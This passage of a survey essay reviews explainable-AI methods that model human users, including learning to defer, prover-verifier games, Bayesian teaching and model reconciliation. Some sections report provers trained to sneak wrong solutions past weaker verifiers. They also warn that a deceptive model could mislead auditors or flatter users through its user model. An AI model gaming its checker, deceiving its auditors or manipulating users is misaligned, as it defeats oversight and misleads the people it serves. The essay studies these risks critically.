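If one model has an estimate of 20 seconds with an uncertainty of 1, and another has 22 seconds with an uncertainty of 6, the method tests the second because it might be much faster: its estimate minus its uncertainty is 16 seconds, compared with 19 for the first.

Seven machine learning researchers tested ten decision trees for predicting income, and nine tested ten trees for classifying mushrooms. Response times fell during the search and ended about as low as those for the best trees chosen by rules of thumb. With so few people, the differences were not statistically significant. The search settled on a tree with few nodes and short paths for the mushroom data, and one with few features for the income data. If these trends are real, the best rule of thumb depends on the task.

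Simulations support this more strongly. Lage and colleagues assumed that one measure captured what people find easy, then searched for trees using a different measure. The best tree by the first measure could rank far down the list produced by the second. Using the first measure on a small sample of cases often worked better than calculating the second precisely.

### Learning what to show people

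The search can only choose among models that already exist. Hilgard, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Representations by Humans, for Humans*, train the system itself, using a neural network *ĥ* that imitates people's decisions. Because *ĥ* is a formula, a program can calculate how to improve what people see. If *φ(x)* is the picture or other representation that the system makes from input *x*, training alternates between people and the imitation:

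1. Show people the current representations and record their decisions.
2. Fit *ĥ* to those decisions.
3. Adjust *φ* to minimise the average of *ℓ(y, ĥ(φ(x)))*, then return to step 1.

Training requires inputs with known outcomes, plus a new set of human decisions in every round. The imitation of the user doesn't have to be accurate everywhere, as long as it indicates which small changes would help.

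In one experiment, 12 computer science students saw flat pictures of three-dimensional clouds of points and judged whether each cloud contained an X or an O. The system learned the angle from which to draw the clouds. Accuracy rose from 68% in the first round to 91% in the fifth. The students had also had more practice by then, but no amount of practice would have made some of the early pictures readable, including some that a machine could classify perfectly. The system could also learn a user's habits. Someone who associated straight lines with X could teach it to draw any cloud containing an X with many points in a line.

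A larger experiment used about 6,000 decisions on real loans. Online workers saw the details of a loan and a computer-generated face whose expression the system controlled. Hilgard and colleagues made sure participants knew the face represented an algorithmic assistant, not the applicant.

| What people saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Loan details only | 57.5% |
| Details and face, after six rounds of training | 69% |
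| Details and a predicted probability | about 70% |
| (The model alone) | 73% |

The faces therefore helped, but no more than a number would have. They conveyed more than "approve" or "refuse", because people became less accurate when the researchers swapped faces between loans for which *ĥ* predicted the same decision.

The method may be more useful when people have information the system lacks. Hilgard and colleagues simulated doctors who judge a patient's risk based on diabetes, heart disease and how long the patient waited before coming to hospital. The model's inputs exclude the waiting time but include race and income, which are correlated with it. The most accurate model uses both and is right 89% of the time. A simulated doctor who adds the waiting time to this model's score is right only 67% of the time, because the score already partly accounts for it through race and income. Training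 the model against that doctor raised the doctor's accuracy to 100%. A model can achieve this by ignoring race and income, although it would then be less accurate on its own.

### The most accurate model and the best teammate

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, build a simple user into the loss. For each case, this user either accepts the model's recommendation or solves the case alone. A correct decision earns 1, a mistake costs *β*, and solving the case takes effort worth *λ*. If the user is right with probability *a* when working alone, accepting pays better whenever the model's confidence is at least

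*a − λ / (1 + β)*

For a user who is always right when working alone, with *β* = 1 and *λ* = 0.5, the threshold is 75%. Below that threshold, the model's accuracy makes no difference because the user ignores the recommendation.

Suppose a lender can choose between two models for 100 applications, both of which state their confidence accurately:

- Model A is sure about 40 files and right about all of them. It is less sure about the other 60, and right about 44.
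- Model B is sure about 60 files and right about 58. On the other 40 it does no better than a coin toss, and is right about 20.

Model A is right 84 times and model B only 78. With model A, a loan officer who is always right accepts 40 recommendations and works through 60 files, for a total of 40 + 60 × 0.5 = 70. With model B, the officer accepts 60 and works through 40, for a total of 58 − 2 + 40 × 0.5 = 76. The less accurate model is better for this officer, but not for every officer:

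| Officer | Total with model A | Total with model B |
|---|---|---|
| Always right, mistakes cost 1 | 70 | 76 |
| Always right, mistakes cost 5 | 70 | 68 |
| Right 80% of the time, mistakes cost 1 | 68 | 60 |

The officer in the last row accepts all of model A's recommendations, because even the less certain ones are nearly as accurate as the officer's own decisions and accepting them takes no effort. If a lender trained its model for the wrong officer, the officer and model together could perform worse than if the lender had ignored the officer in training.

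Bansal and colleagues trained two kinds of classifier on six datasets for the simulated user in the first row, without human participants. On an invented dataset, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 86% to 69% while the simulated user's average payoff rose from 0.593 to 0.654. But on all four real datasets, the payoff fell for both kinds of classifier, even though the quantity that training was meant to increase usually rose.

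In four of those eight cases the payoff ended at 0.5, which is what this user earns by always working alone. The classifiers had presumably stopped being confident enough for the user to accept anything. A likely cause is that the loss penalizes a classifier's uncertainty twice. If a classifier is 80% sure and right 80% of the time, accepting its answers earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average. But the loss scores a right answer as only 0.6 and a wrong one as −0.6, which averages 0.36, less than the 0.5 from working alone.

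The researchers suspected that training had got stuck, so they tried every linear classifier on simplified versions of the data, but the mismatch remained. When they searched for the highest actual payoff instead, they found classifiers that improved it on four of the six datasets, so this loss was a poor way to find better teammates.

### Learning when to hand over

*Learning to defer* lets the system decide who handles each case. It either answers or passes the case to a person, whose answer is final. According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), Madras and colleagues introduced the problem in this form. If *r(x)* is 1 when the system defers and 0 when it answers, the loss is the error rate of the team:

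*average of (1 − r(x)) · [f(x) ≠ y] + r(x) · [h ≠ y]*

Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The best rule is to defer whenever the person is at least as likely as the model to be right on such a case.

This loss is hard to minimise directly because it jumps between 0 and 1. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the model one extra output, "defer", and replace the loss with

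*−log p(y) − [h = y] · log p(defer)*

Here *p(y)* is the probability the model assigns to the true answer and *p(defer)* the probability it assigns to deferring. If the person got a training case wrong, the second term disappears, so deferring does not reduce the loss. Suppose that, for files of a certain kind, the likelier outcome has a probability of 70% and the officer is right 80% of the time. The loss is lowest when the model assigns 0.7/1.8 ≈ 39% to that outcome, 17% to the other and 0.8/1.8 ≈ 44% to deferring, so it correctly defers.

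Training requires the input, the true answer and the person's own decision for every case. A lender would have its officers' past decisions, but it would not know whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid.

Mozannar and Sontag show that training the model first and then comparing its confidence with the person's can fail. Suppose an expert is perfect on the larger of two groups, and the model can only separate cases with a straight line. A model trained alone is fitted to both groups and may separate neither properly. If it is trained together with the deferral rule, it can leave the larger group to the expert and fit the smaller one.

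Their proof that the new loss leads to the best rule assumes a model that can represent any function. Later work by Mozannar and others, summarised in *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026), showed that minimising such losses can fail to produce a good linear model and deferral rule even when one such pair makes no errors. Newer losses fix this for many restricted models, and *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* extends the guarantees to several experts.

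The guarantees still treat the person's accuracy as fixed. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) tested this assumption with 226 people and 33,900 observations. People whose deferred cases came mostly from one class were less accurate overall than people who received a more balanced set. An officer's past decisions can therefore overstate how well they will do once a model sends them only the difficult files, especially if nearly all of those applicants default.

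### Solutions that a weaker reader can check

A language model can produce a long solution that its user has to check. *Hard2Verify* (2025) found that three models were right more often when judging the steps of their own mathematical solutions than when writing them. If checking is easier than solving, a weak reader might be able to check a stronger writer's work, provided the writer makes it easy to follow.

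Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a large language model, the *prover*, to write for a small one, the *verifier*. They used school mathematics problems with known answers, and each round had two stages:

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its loss is the average of *−log σ(V(correct) − V(incorrect))*, where *V* is its score and *σ* turns the difference into a probability.
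2. The prover learns two roles. In its "helpful" role, it earns a reward for correct solutions with high scores. In its "sneaky" role, it earns a reward for incorrect solutions with high scores.

The next round's verifier also trains on solutions from the new prover, including the sneaky ones. The training uses no human judgements beyond the known answers.

The researchers then tested the solutions on 75 people, who made 15,983 judgements with at most 45 seconds for each. When the prover was trained only to be correct, its solutions became harder for people to judge, and later in training they were largely unintelligible. When it was trained with the verifier, people could judge its helpful solutions as well as those from before training. Its accuracy also rose well above its level before training, to about 60%, but the prover trained only to be correct reached 80%. Kirchner and colleagues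 call this loss of accuracy a *legibility tax*.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) uses two models to avoid the tax. One solves the problem, and the other, a *translator*, rewrites the solution for the verifier while keeping the answer. The translator's answers were right 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for a single model trained in the ordinary prover-verifier game. The single model did not reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of its low score. Kim and Lee did not test the rewritten solutions on people.

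A rewritten solution can be easy to check without describing how the solver found the answer. Such a solution is enough for a user who only wants to know whether the answer is right, but not for an auditor who wants to know what the solver relied on.

### Learning the proxy's faults

Rawshan and colleagues propose training explanations against CoAX, their cognitive model of people guessing a system's output. They also warn that relying on CoAX too heavily could lead developers to neglect other goals, and cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the lender trained its attribution tables this way, each table could end up with one long bar pointing towards the decision, and a simulated applicant who adds up the bars would always guess correctly. The bar could belong to any feature, so the tables could score perfectly without showing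 applicants why the lender refused them.

Something similar happened in Kirchner and colleagues' experiments when the verifier was far too small, with one ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power. Asked for the age of a girl's father, the prover filled its solution with phrases about "useful notations" and answered 385 dollars, when the correct answer was 45. A verifier as large as the prover also led to poor legibility, possibly because the prover could more easily anticipate the verifier's mistakes.

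One remedy is to keep retraining the proxy on outputs that fool it. In the prover-verifier game, sneaky provers generally needed more training to fool later verifiers, but this doesn't guarantee that people benefit. In another version, the researchers rewarded the prover only for high scores until fewer than a fifth of its solutions were correct, then retrained the verifier on them. The verifiers generally became harder to fool over the rounds, but ten people in a pilot study became no better at judging the solutions. The pilot is weak evidence, because people saw the rounds in order over a month and may have learned or become tired.

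Testing on people is more reliable, since the proxy's mistakes cannot inflate the results. Hilgard and colleagues tested on people in every round, so their 69% figure describes real decisions. They did not compare this method with training against a proxy fitted only once, so the benefit of repeated testing is uncertain. Tests also have to include what matters to users, because applicants who only had to guess the lender's decision would also do well with the single long bar.

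Developers could also train against several proxies, in the hope that they have different faults. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) compares such proxies, although it trains nothing against them. It uses 84,396 reasoning traces from 12 models. For problems that all 12 had answered correctly, weaker language models were given the opening parts of the traces, and the study recorded how often they reached the right answer. Rankings of the 12 models based on two weaker models' results had a correlation of 0.90, and the most accurate of the 12, GPT-OSS-120B, came second to last.

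The agreement suggests the ranking does not depend on one reader's quirks. But it also means a second language model adds little protection against faults that both share. No people read the traces. The rules of thumb that Lage and colleagues tested agreed with each other much less. A model that does well on all of them is less likely to be exploiting a fault in one, though the right measure of what people find easy may not be among them.

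A third approach is to keep the system close to what people have already seen. Hilgard and colleagues estimated how uncertain *ĥ* was as the representations changed, and stopped adjusting the faces if the uncertainty doubled. This limit took effect only in the first round, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether it helped. Kirchner and colleagues penalised the prover for moving too far from its starting point, but the penalty was small, and the prover trained only for correctness became unintelligible despite it. A larger penalty might have preserved legibility but reduced accuracy.

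### The cost in human hours

Computing sparsity takes no human time. The other methods need people to build the user model or to check the result. The table includes only time spent on the tasks. For the first two rows, it assumes 30 seconds per answer, which is close to the average in a pilot study by Lage and colleagues.

| Method | Human input | Approximate hours |
|---|---|---|
| Response-time prior, income data | 7 people, 12 models, 8 questions on each | 6 |
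| Faces for loan decisions | About 6,000 decisions | 50 |
| Building CoAX | 20 people for an hour, 335 for about 35 minutes | 215 |
| Testing the checkable solutions | 15,983 judgements of up to 45 seconds | Up to 200 |

The first row is low because the same few researchers tested every model. Lage and colleagues had hoped to use online workers, but the workers' answers varied too much. Average times for two models were 31.6 and 30.9 seconds, with overlapping margins. Lage and colleagues also estimated that one full search with groups of online workers would cost about $1,000.

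Sparsity may therefore be good enough for a lender choosing between short decision trees. People followed the trees produced by the six hours of testing about as quickly as the best trees chosen by a rule of thumb. Testing can still provide evidence about which rule to use. Lage and colleagues cite a case where doctors preferred longer decision trees to shorter ones, so a lender that never tests its rule might optimise for the opposite of what its users want.

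A user model can be worth the effort of building if developers reuse it. CoAX took over 200 hours of participants' time, but a developer can run it on any number of explanations, as long as the users and the task remain similar. Developers have less opportunity to reuse a user model in learning to defer, because a new expert may need a new set of recorded decisions.

Computers can replace some human labels. PRM800K, an earlier dataset for training models to check mathematics, needed about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps, which would take over 6,000 hours at 30 seconds each. *LeanPRM* (2026) pairs each step of a written proof with a formal version that a program can verify, and uses the result as the label. With the same model and amount of training, the resulting checker did better than one trained on the human labels on four of five benchmarks, including by 14.4 percentage points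 on LeanPRM's own benchmark. This works because a step's validity does not depend on who reads it. To learn which valid steps a particular reader can follow, a developer still has to ask readers.

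## Systems that keep a model of the user while explaining

A lender can tailor its explanations to each applicant without changing its scorecard. The refused applicant in the first section believed that the score depends on income, so a sentence saying that the scorecard has no income feature would probably help them more than the whole table of points. An applicant who already knows this would learn nothing from the sentence. To choose a useful explanation, the lender needs a model of what each applicant believes, and has to update it as the applicant learns.

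### Choosing examples that change a belief

*Bayesian teaching* treats an explanation as a piece of teaching. *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) divides it into four parts: a target *Θ* that the user should come to believe, an explanation *x*, a learner model and a teacher model. The learner model, *P_L(Θ | x)*, is how strongly the user will believe the target after seeing *x*. The teacher model is the probability of choosing each explanation:

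*P_T(x | Θ) ∝ P_L(Θ | x) · P(x)*

*P(x)* is the probability of choosing *x* before considering the learner, and the symbol ∝ means the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1.

Suppose an applicant thinks the lender decides either by income or by how much of the credit limit is in use, and the second hypothesis is right. Under each hypothesis, the corresponding factor predicts 90% of decisions. The lender can show the applicant one real past case. The table gives the applicant's belief in the right hypothesis after seeing that case.

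| Past case | Applicant who starts at 20% | Applicant who starts at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| High income, light borrowing, approved | 20% | 90% |
| High income, heavy borrowing, refused | 69% | 99% |
| High income, heavy borrowing, approved | 3% | 50% |

The case in the top row fits both hypotheses equally well, so it doesn't change either applicant's beliefs. The refusal in the middle row is nine times as likely under the right hypothesis as under the wrong one. If *P(x)* is the same for all three cases, the formula picks this refusal 75% of the time for the first applicant, but only 41% of the time for the second, who has little left to learn from it. The bottom row is a real case but an exception to the lender's usual pattern, and it would leave the first applicant almost certain of the wrong hypothesis.

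*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) tested the method with an image classifier. Participants saw a photograph and two possible labels, such as "barn" and "flagpole", and predicted which label the classifier had chosen. Some also saw two example photographs for each label, with saliency maps. The researchers used an altered copy of the classifier as their learner model and chose examples that would lead this copy to the classifier's answer.

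| Correct predictions | No explanation (76 people) | Examples and maps (66 people) |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 49.8% | 55.0% |
| When the classifier was right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| When the classifier was wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |

Without explanations, people mostly expected the classifier to agree with them. The explanations made them more willing to predict a mistake, which improved their overall accuracy because the researchers had chosen twice as many misclassified images as correctly classified ones. If people's accuracy on each kind of image stayed the same, the explanations would lower their overall accuracy whenever the classifier was right on more than about 64% of images.

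The saliency maps also seem to have had more effect than the examples. Across all 631 participants, adding examples made no significant difference, although well-chosen examples were better than random ones when the classifier was right. The experiment used the same learner model for everybody, so it tested teaching aimed at a typical viewer. People who saw explanations differed more from one another than people who did not, so a model of each viewer might have helped, but the researchers did not try one.

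### Correcting a user's picture of a plan

Planning programs work out a sequence of actions that reaches a goal at the lowest cost. Users may find a good plan strange because they are wrong about the situation or about what the robot can do. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, explain such a plan by correcting the user's model until the plan looks right. If *π* is the plan and *M′* is the user's model after the corrections, the explanation is *complete* when

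*C(π, M′) = C\*(M′)*

where *C(π, M′)* is what the plan would cost according to *M′*, and *C\*(M′)* is the cost of the cheapest plan according to *M′*. A search program tries corrections until it finds the smallest set that satisfies the equation. Every correction has to agree with the robot's own model, so the program can't invent a convenient obstacle.

Suppose a delivery robot has to cross an office building. The user thinks it could go through the hallway in 3 minutes, the courtyard in 5 or the basement in 8, but it takes the basement. The robot's map differs from the user's in three ways: builders have closed the hallway, the courtyard gate is locked, and a storeroom upstairs has moved. If the robot reports only the closed hallway, the courtyard still looks faster to the user. If it also reports the locked gate, the basement becomes the best route on the user's map too. These two corrections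 are the smallest complete explanation, and the robot doesn't need to mention the storeroom.

A complete explanation can stop working when the user learns something else. Suppose the back stairs now have a ramp that leads to a locked door, and the user knows about neither. The robot can leave both out of its explanation. But if a colleague later mentions only the ramp, the user will think there was a 4-minute route after all, until somebody tells them about the door. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation *monotonic* if no further true correction can undo it. Monotonic explanations are usually longer.

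Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested these ideas using maps of a building after a disaster. In the first part of the study, 22 people explained 12 routes by marking changes on a teammate's outdated map. Those who could write as much as they liked mostly marked every difference between the maps, while those asked to use as little information as possible mostly produced the smallest complete explanation.

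In the second part, 27 people saw a robot's route on an outdated map and judged whether it was the best one. They earned 50 points for a right answer and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for an explanation. A large majority judged correctly after an explanation. Some explanations proved only that the route was possible, and people usually recognised that these did not show it was the best, so they weren't approving every route that came with an explanation.

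The robot could also avoid explaining by taking the route the user expects. In the study, the robot's best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections. The plans that already looked best on the user's map needed none, but cost 16. People still asked for an explanation of these plans about a third of the time. The formal method assumes that users can find the best plan on their own map, but these users were evidently not sure they had found it.

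The biggest assumption is that the robot has access to the user's model. In the experiment it did, because the researchers had given participants the outdated map. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls this assumption unrealistic for robots that help people at home, because those people can't be expected to describe everything they believe. In its system, a language model uses the user's question to predict where the user's model differs from the robot's.

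Modelling what people in general get wrong takes less work than modelling each user. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) takes this approach to choosing physical exercises. A simple model, fitted to laypeople's choices, predicts which exercise they would pick, and the explanation contrasts that exercise with the AI's recommendation. This may be enough when most people make the same mistake, but it can't help someone whose mistake is unusual.

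### Explaining in conversation

A conversation gives a system a way to learn what a particular user believes. Spillner, Zargham and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Uncommon Ground*, propose an agent that stores its past interactions with a user and estimates which of its information would be new to them. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) go further in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*. They want language models to teach people about language models, much as a tutor teaches a student. *Agentic interpretability*, as they define it, has three components:

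- *Proactive assistance.* The model offers clarifications and suggests what to look at next, without waiting for the right question.
- *Multi-turn interaction.* The user's understanding develops over a long exchange.
- *A mutual mental model.* The language model maintains a representation of what the user knows and misunderstands, while the user builds a better mental model of the language model.

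A system can represent the user explicitly, for example in a diagram of what the user has said they understand. It can also do so implicitly, as when a chatbot's answers take account of the user's earlier remark that they know nothing about gravitational waves. Kim and colleagues contrast this approach with *inspective* methods, which examine the model's internal parts. Their paper proposes the approach and reports no experiments.

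These systems are hard to evaluate because the user's replies are part of the method. Two loan officers who ask different questions will receive different explanations, so there is no fixed explanation to score. If one officer then predicts the lender's model better, the cause could be the method, the questions or the officer. Kim and colleagues call this "human-entangled-in-the-loop" evaluation. They suggest testing whether users can predict the model afterwards or do better at a final task. They also suggest using language models as stand-in users during development. Researchers can still assign people to different methods at random and compare the averages, but they will need more people because the conversations vary.

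Kim and colleagues also accept that their approach is a poor choice for high-stakes safety work if the model may be deceptive. A conversation can miss important behaviour, and a deceptive model with an accurate picture of its auditor's beliefs could mislead the auditor more easily. They suggest questioning a model while researchers alter its internal activity, because a false story might then be hard to keep consistent. The idea is plausible but untested. They also point out that even cooperative models often can't report why they behave as they do.

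*SIMXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment comparing two chatbots that explain a machine learning model. The paper's own system, SimXAI, uses a language model to interpret a user's question, call one of 11 functions (such as "explain why this prediction was made") and put the result into words. The other, TalkToModel, is older and relies on a hand-built grammar. Thirty people used both, in random order, to answer questions about a model that predicts diabetes. Both chatbots had the same explanations available.

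| | TalkToModel | SimXAI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 59.0% | 92.1% |
| Messages per correct answer | 2.70 | 1.32 |
| Preferred overall | 16.7% | 80.0% |

This is a large improvement, but little of it comes from user modelling. SimXAI receives the question and the conversation so far, so it can identify what "it" refers to in a follow-up question. Nguyen and colleagues describe no estimate of what the user believes or misunderstands, and SimXAI mostly provides information only when the user asks for it. It therefore has the second of Kim and colleagues' components but very little of the other two. People did better because they could get the information they asked for. A user who never thinks to ask whether income counts would still not find out. The explanations also contained the answers to the test questions, so the test did not measure whether people could predict the diabetes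 model's output for new patients.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach four of the world's best players some of what it had learned. They searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that explain why it chooses one line of play over another. They kept a pattern only if another AI program could learn it from examples and AlphaZero's games represented it better than human games did. They then turned the remaining patterns into chess puzzles.

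In one puzzle, for example, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero's solution first moved the bishop further forward, which would provoke a pawn move that weakened the opponent's position, and then retreated it to the natural square. In some lines, the weakness made a queen sacrifice possible.

Each grandmaster solved 12 or 16 puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved the same number of new puzzles based on the same ideas.

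| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Together, the four players found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying its solutions and in 24 of 52 afterwards. All four improved, but there was no control group, and the later puzzles may have been easier. An answer also counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the players may have learned partly to guess its style. Their comments suggest that they learned more than that, because they could often explain the purpose of a surprising move.

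The method includes a rough model of what human players already know, based on their recorded games. It has no model of any individual grandmaster, and Schut and colleagues used only another program to test whether an idea was teachable. A tutor that followed each player's reasoning might have done better. In the final round, the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another. A player who has considered the right move and rejected it needs to know why their objection is wrong, and another example may not help. Kim and colleagues, who include one of the chess researchers, imagine a language model that would tutor players in this way.

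### Adapting help to the person's reliance

Other systems model how a person uses advice instead of what they believe. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found that people's rates of over-reliance stayed stable during an experiment. Personality questionnaires barely predicted these rates, so a system would have to measure them by watching what people do.

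Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) built on this in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, adapting the type of help to each person's measured rate of overreliance. Their exploratory analysis found that people used the same help differently depending on what help they had received before. A system that adapts its help to a user may therefore change how that user responds to help, and its earlier measurements may no longer apply.

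*Adjust for Trust* adapts to people's latest trust rating instead. In its experiments, doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. The researchers therefore had the AI give reasons for its answer when trust was 4 or less out of 10, and reasons the answer might be wrong when trust was above 8.

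They tested this with the language model Llama-3.1-8B and 60 people answering school science questions. The results below cover questions where the person's first answer differed from the AI's.

| | Same help for everyone | Help adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions, at low or high trust | 58.4% | 67.8% |
| Right answers from the AI rejected, at low trust | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong answers from the AI accepted, at high trust | 56.4% | 42.4% |

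In the earlier experiments with a simulated AI, giving supporting reasons every time worked less well and made doctors less accurate. So the timing of an explanation can matter as well as its content.

In practice, few people would tolerate rating their trust after every question. The researchers tried five ways of inferring trust from behaviour, including one based on how often the AI had recently been right. None scored above 0.5 at detecting low or high trust, on a scale where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms. The researchers also acknowledge that high trust is not always a mistake, because the AI may be reliable.

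*AI Recommendations*, from Harvard's engineering school, describes two experiments in which Buçinca and Gajos used reinforcement learning to choose what help to give people making decisions. In both, people made more accurate decisions than with a system that always gave them the answer, and in many cases they did better than either people or the AI alone. The comparison with the system that always gave the answer can't show how much of the improvement came from adapting to the user, because a better kind of help, given to everyone, might have worked as well.

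### Wrong guesses about the user

When a system is unsure what the user knows, it is usually safer to assume that they know less. If the delivery robot wrongly assumes that the user has not heard about the hallway, it wastes a few seconds repeating something they know. If it wrongly assumes that they have heard, it reports only the locked gate. The hallway then still looks to the user like the fastest route, and they conclude that the robot made a mistake.

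*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes a version of model reconciliation that finds one explanation to suit several possible user models. *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (2019) points out that such methods must either ask the user many questions or provide a lot of information. It instead trains a stand-in for the user in advance, which avoids the questions but works only if new users resemble those in the training data. Even a correct user model may not determine what to say. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that several corrections can be equally small, and that users value some of them more than others.

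The user can also correct the system's model of them. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) describes a research assistant, MyScholarQA, that shows users what it has inferred about them. Users can edit each inference or switch it off, and the assistant highlights the parts of a report that it personalised. A lender's chatbot could display "You seem to think that income affects your score", and the applicant could reply that this is wrong.

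### Personal traits and flattery

A user model built for explaining can reveal more than the user meant to share. Suppose someone refused a loan asks the lender's chatbot what "revolving" means, then whether missing payments while in hospital counts against them. The chatbot could infer that they have had little schooling and have been ill. Neither was in the application, and the lender might use both in its next decision. Even if it doesn't, the chatbot might class them as poorly educated and give them a simpler explanation that leaves out how to contest the refusal.

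One precaution is to store only the user's beliefs about the system, such as "thinks income counts", and delete them when the conversation ends. Showing users the stored profile also helps, but less with language models than with older programs, because a language model's representation of the user may be implicit in its internal activity. A user could delete "little schooling" from the displayed profile and the chatbot could still infer it from their spelling. Kim and colleagues warn that this implicit representation can affect the model's behaviour in subtle and unwanted ways.

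User models also make flattery easier. The teaching formula works towards whatever target the designer sets. If the target is the truth, it favours the case of the heavy borrower whom the lender refused, but if the target is to confirm what the applicant already thinks, it favours that of the heavy borrower whom the lender approved. The applicant would probably find the second case convincing and leave almost certain that income decides, even though every statement in the explanation would be true. Nguyen and colleagues criticise an earlier chatbot whose designers suggested letting it try again until the user found the answer satisfactory, because a plausible answer need not be correct. A designer who rewards satisfaction also risks over-optimising the user model, as described in the previous section.

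The same information about a user can be used to correct their misconceptions or to mislead them. In the exercise study, researchers used the model of laypeople's choices to decide which misconception to address. When the simulated AI had to give a bad recommendation, they used the same model to pick the mistake people were most likely to make themselves. This was a reasonable way to test people, but a company could use such a model to find false claims its customers would accept.

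In a milder example from *Adjust for Trust*, one version of the system displayed "AI is thinking..." for 10 seconds when people's trust was low, although it was doing no extra reasoning. This didn't improve their decisions. Even if it had, any trust it produced would have been unwarranted. The researchers say that user models should not be used to manipulate people, and recommend telling users that the system is modelling their trust. Disclosure gives people a reason to be careful, but it doesn't show them which explanations the system would have given somebody else.

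### One explanation that everyone can inspect

If every applicant has a different conversation, there is no single explanation for a regulator, a journalist or a group of applicants to examine together. An attribution table is the same for everyone who reads it, so people can argue about what it means. Kim and colleagues raise this objection and answer that the model can end each conversation by writing a summary, like the minutes of a meeting, for people to check and improve.

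A summary would help the user more than it would help an auditor, because the model that wrote the explanation also writes the summary and could leave out the same things. The lender could instead keep the full conversation and give every applicant the same table of points, using the chatbot only to help them read it. An auditor could then compare each of the chatbot's statements with the scorecard. To tell whether the chatbot selected true statements to inform the applicant or to please them, the auditor would also need the chatbot's user model at the time and the target it was working towards.
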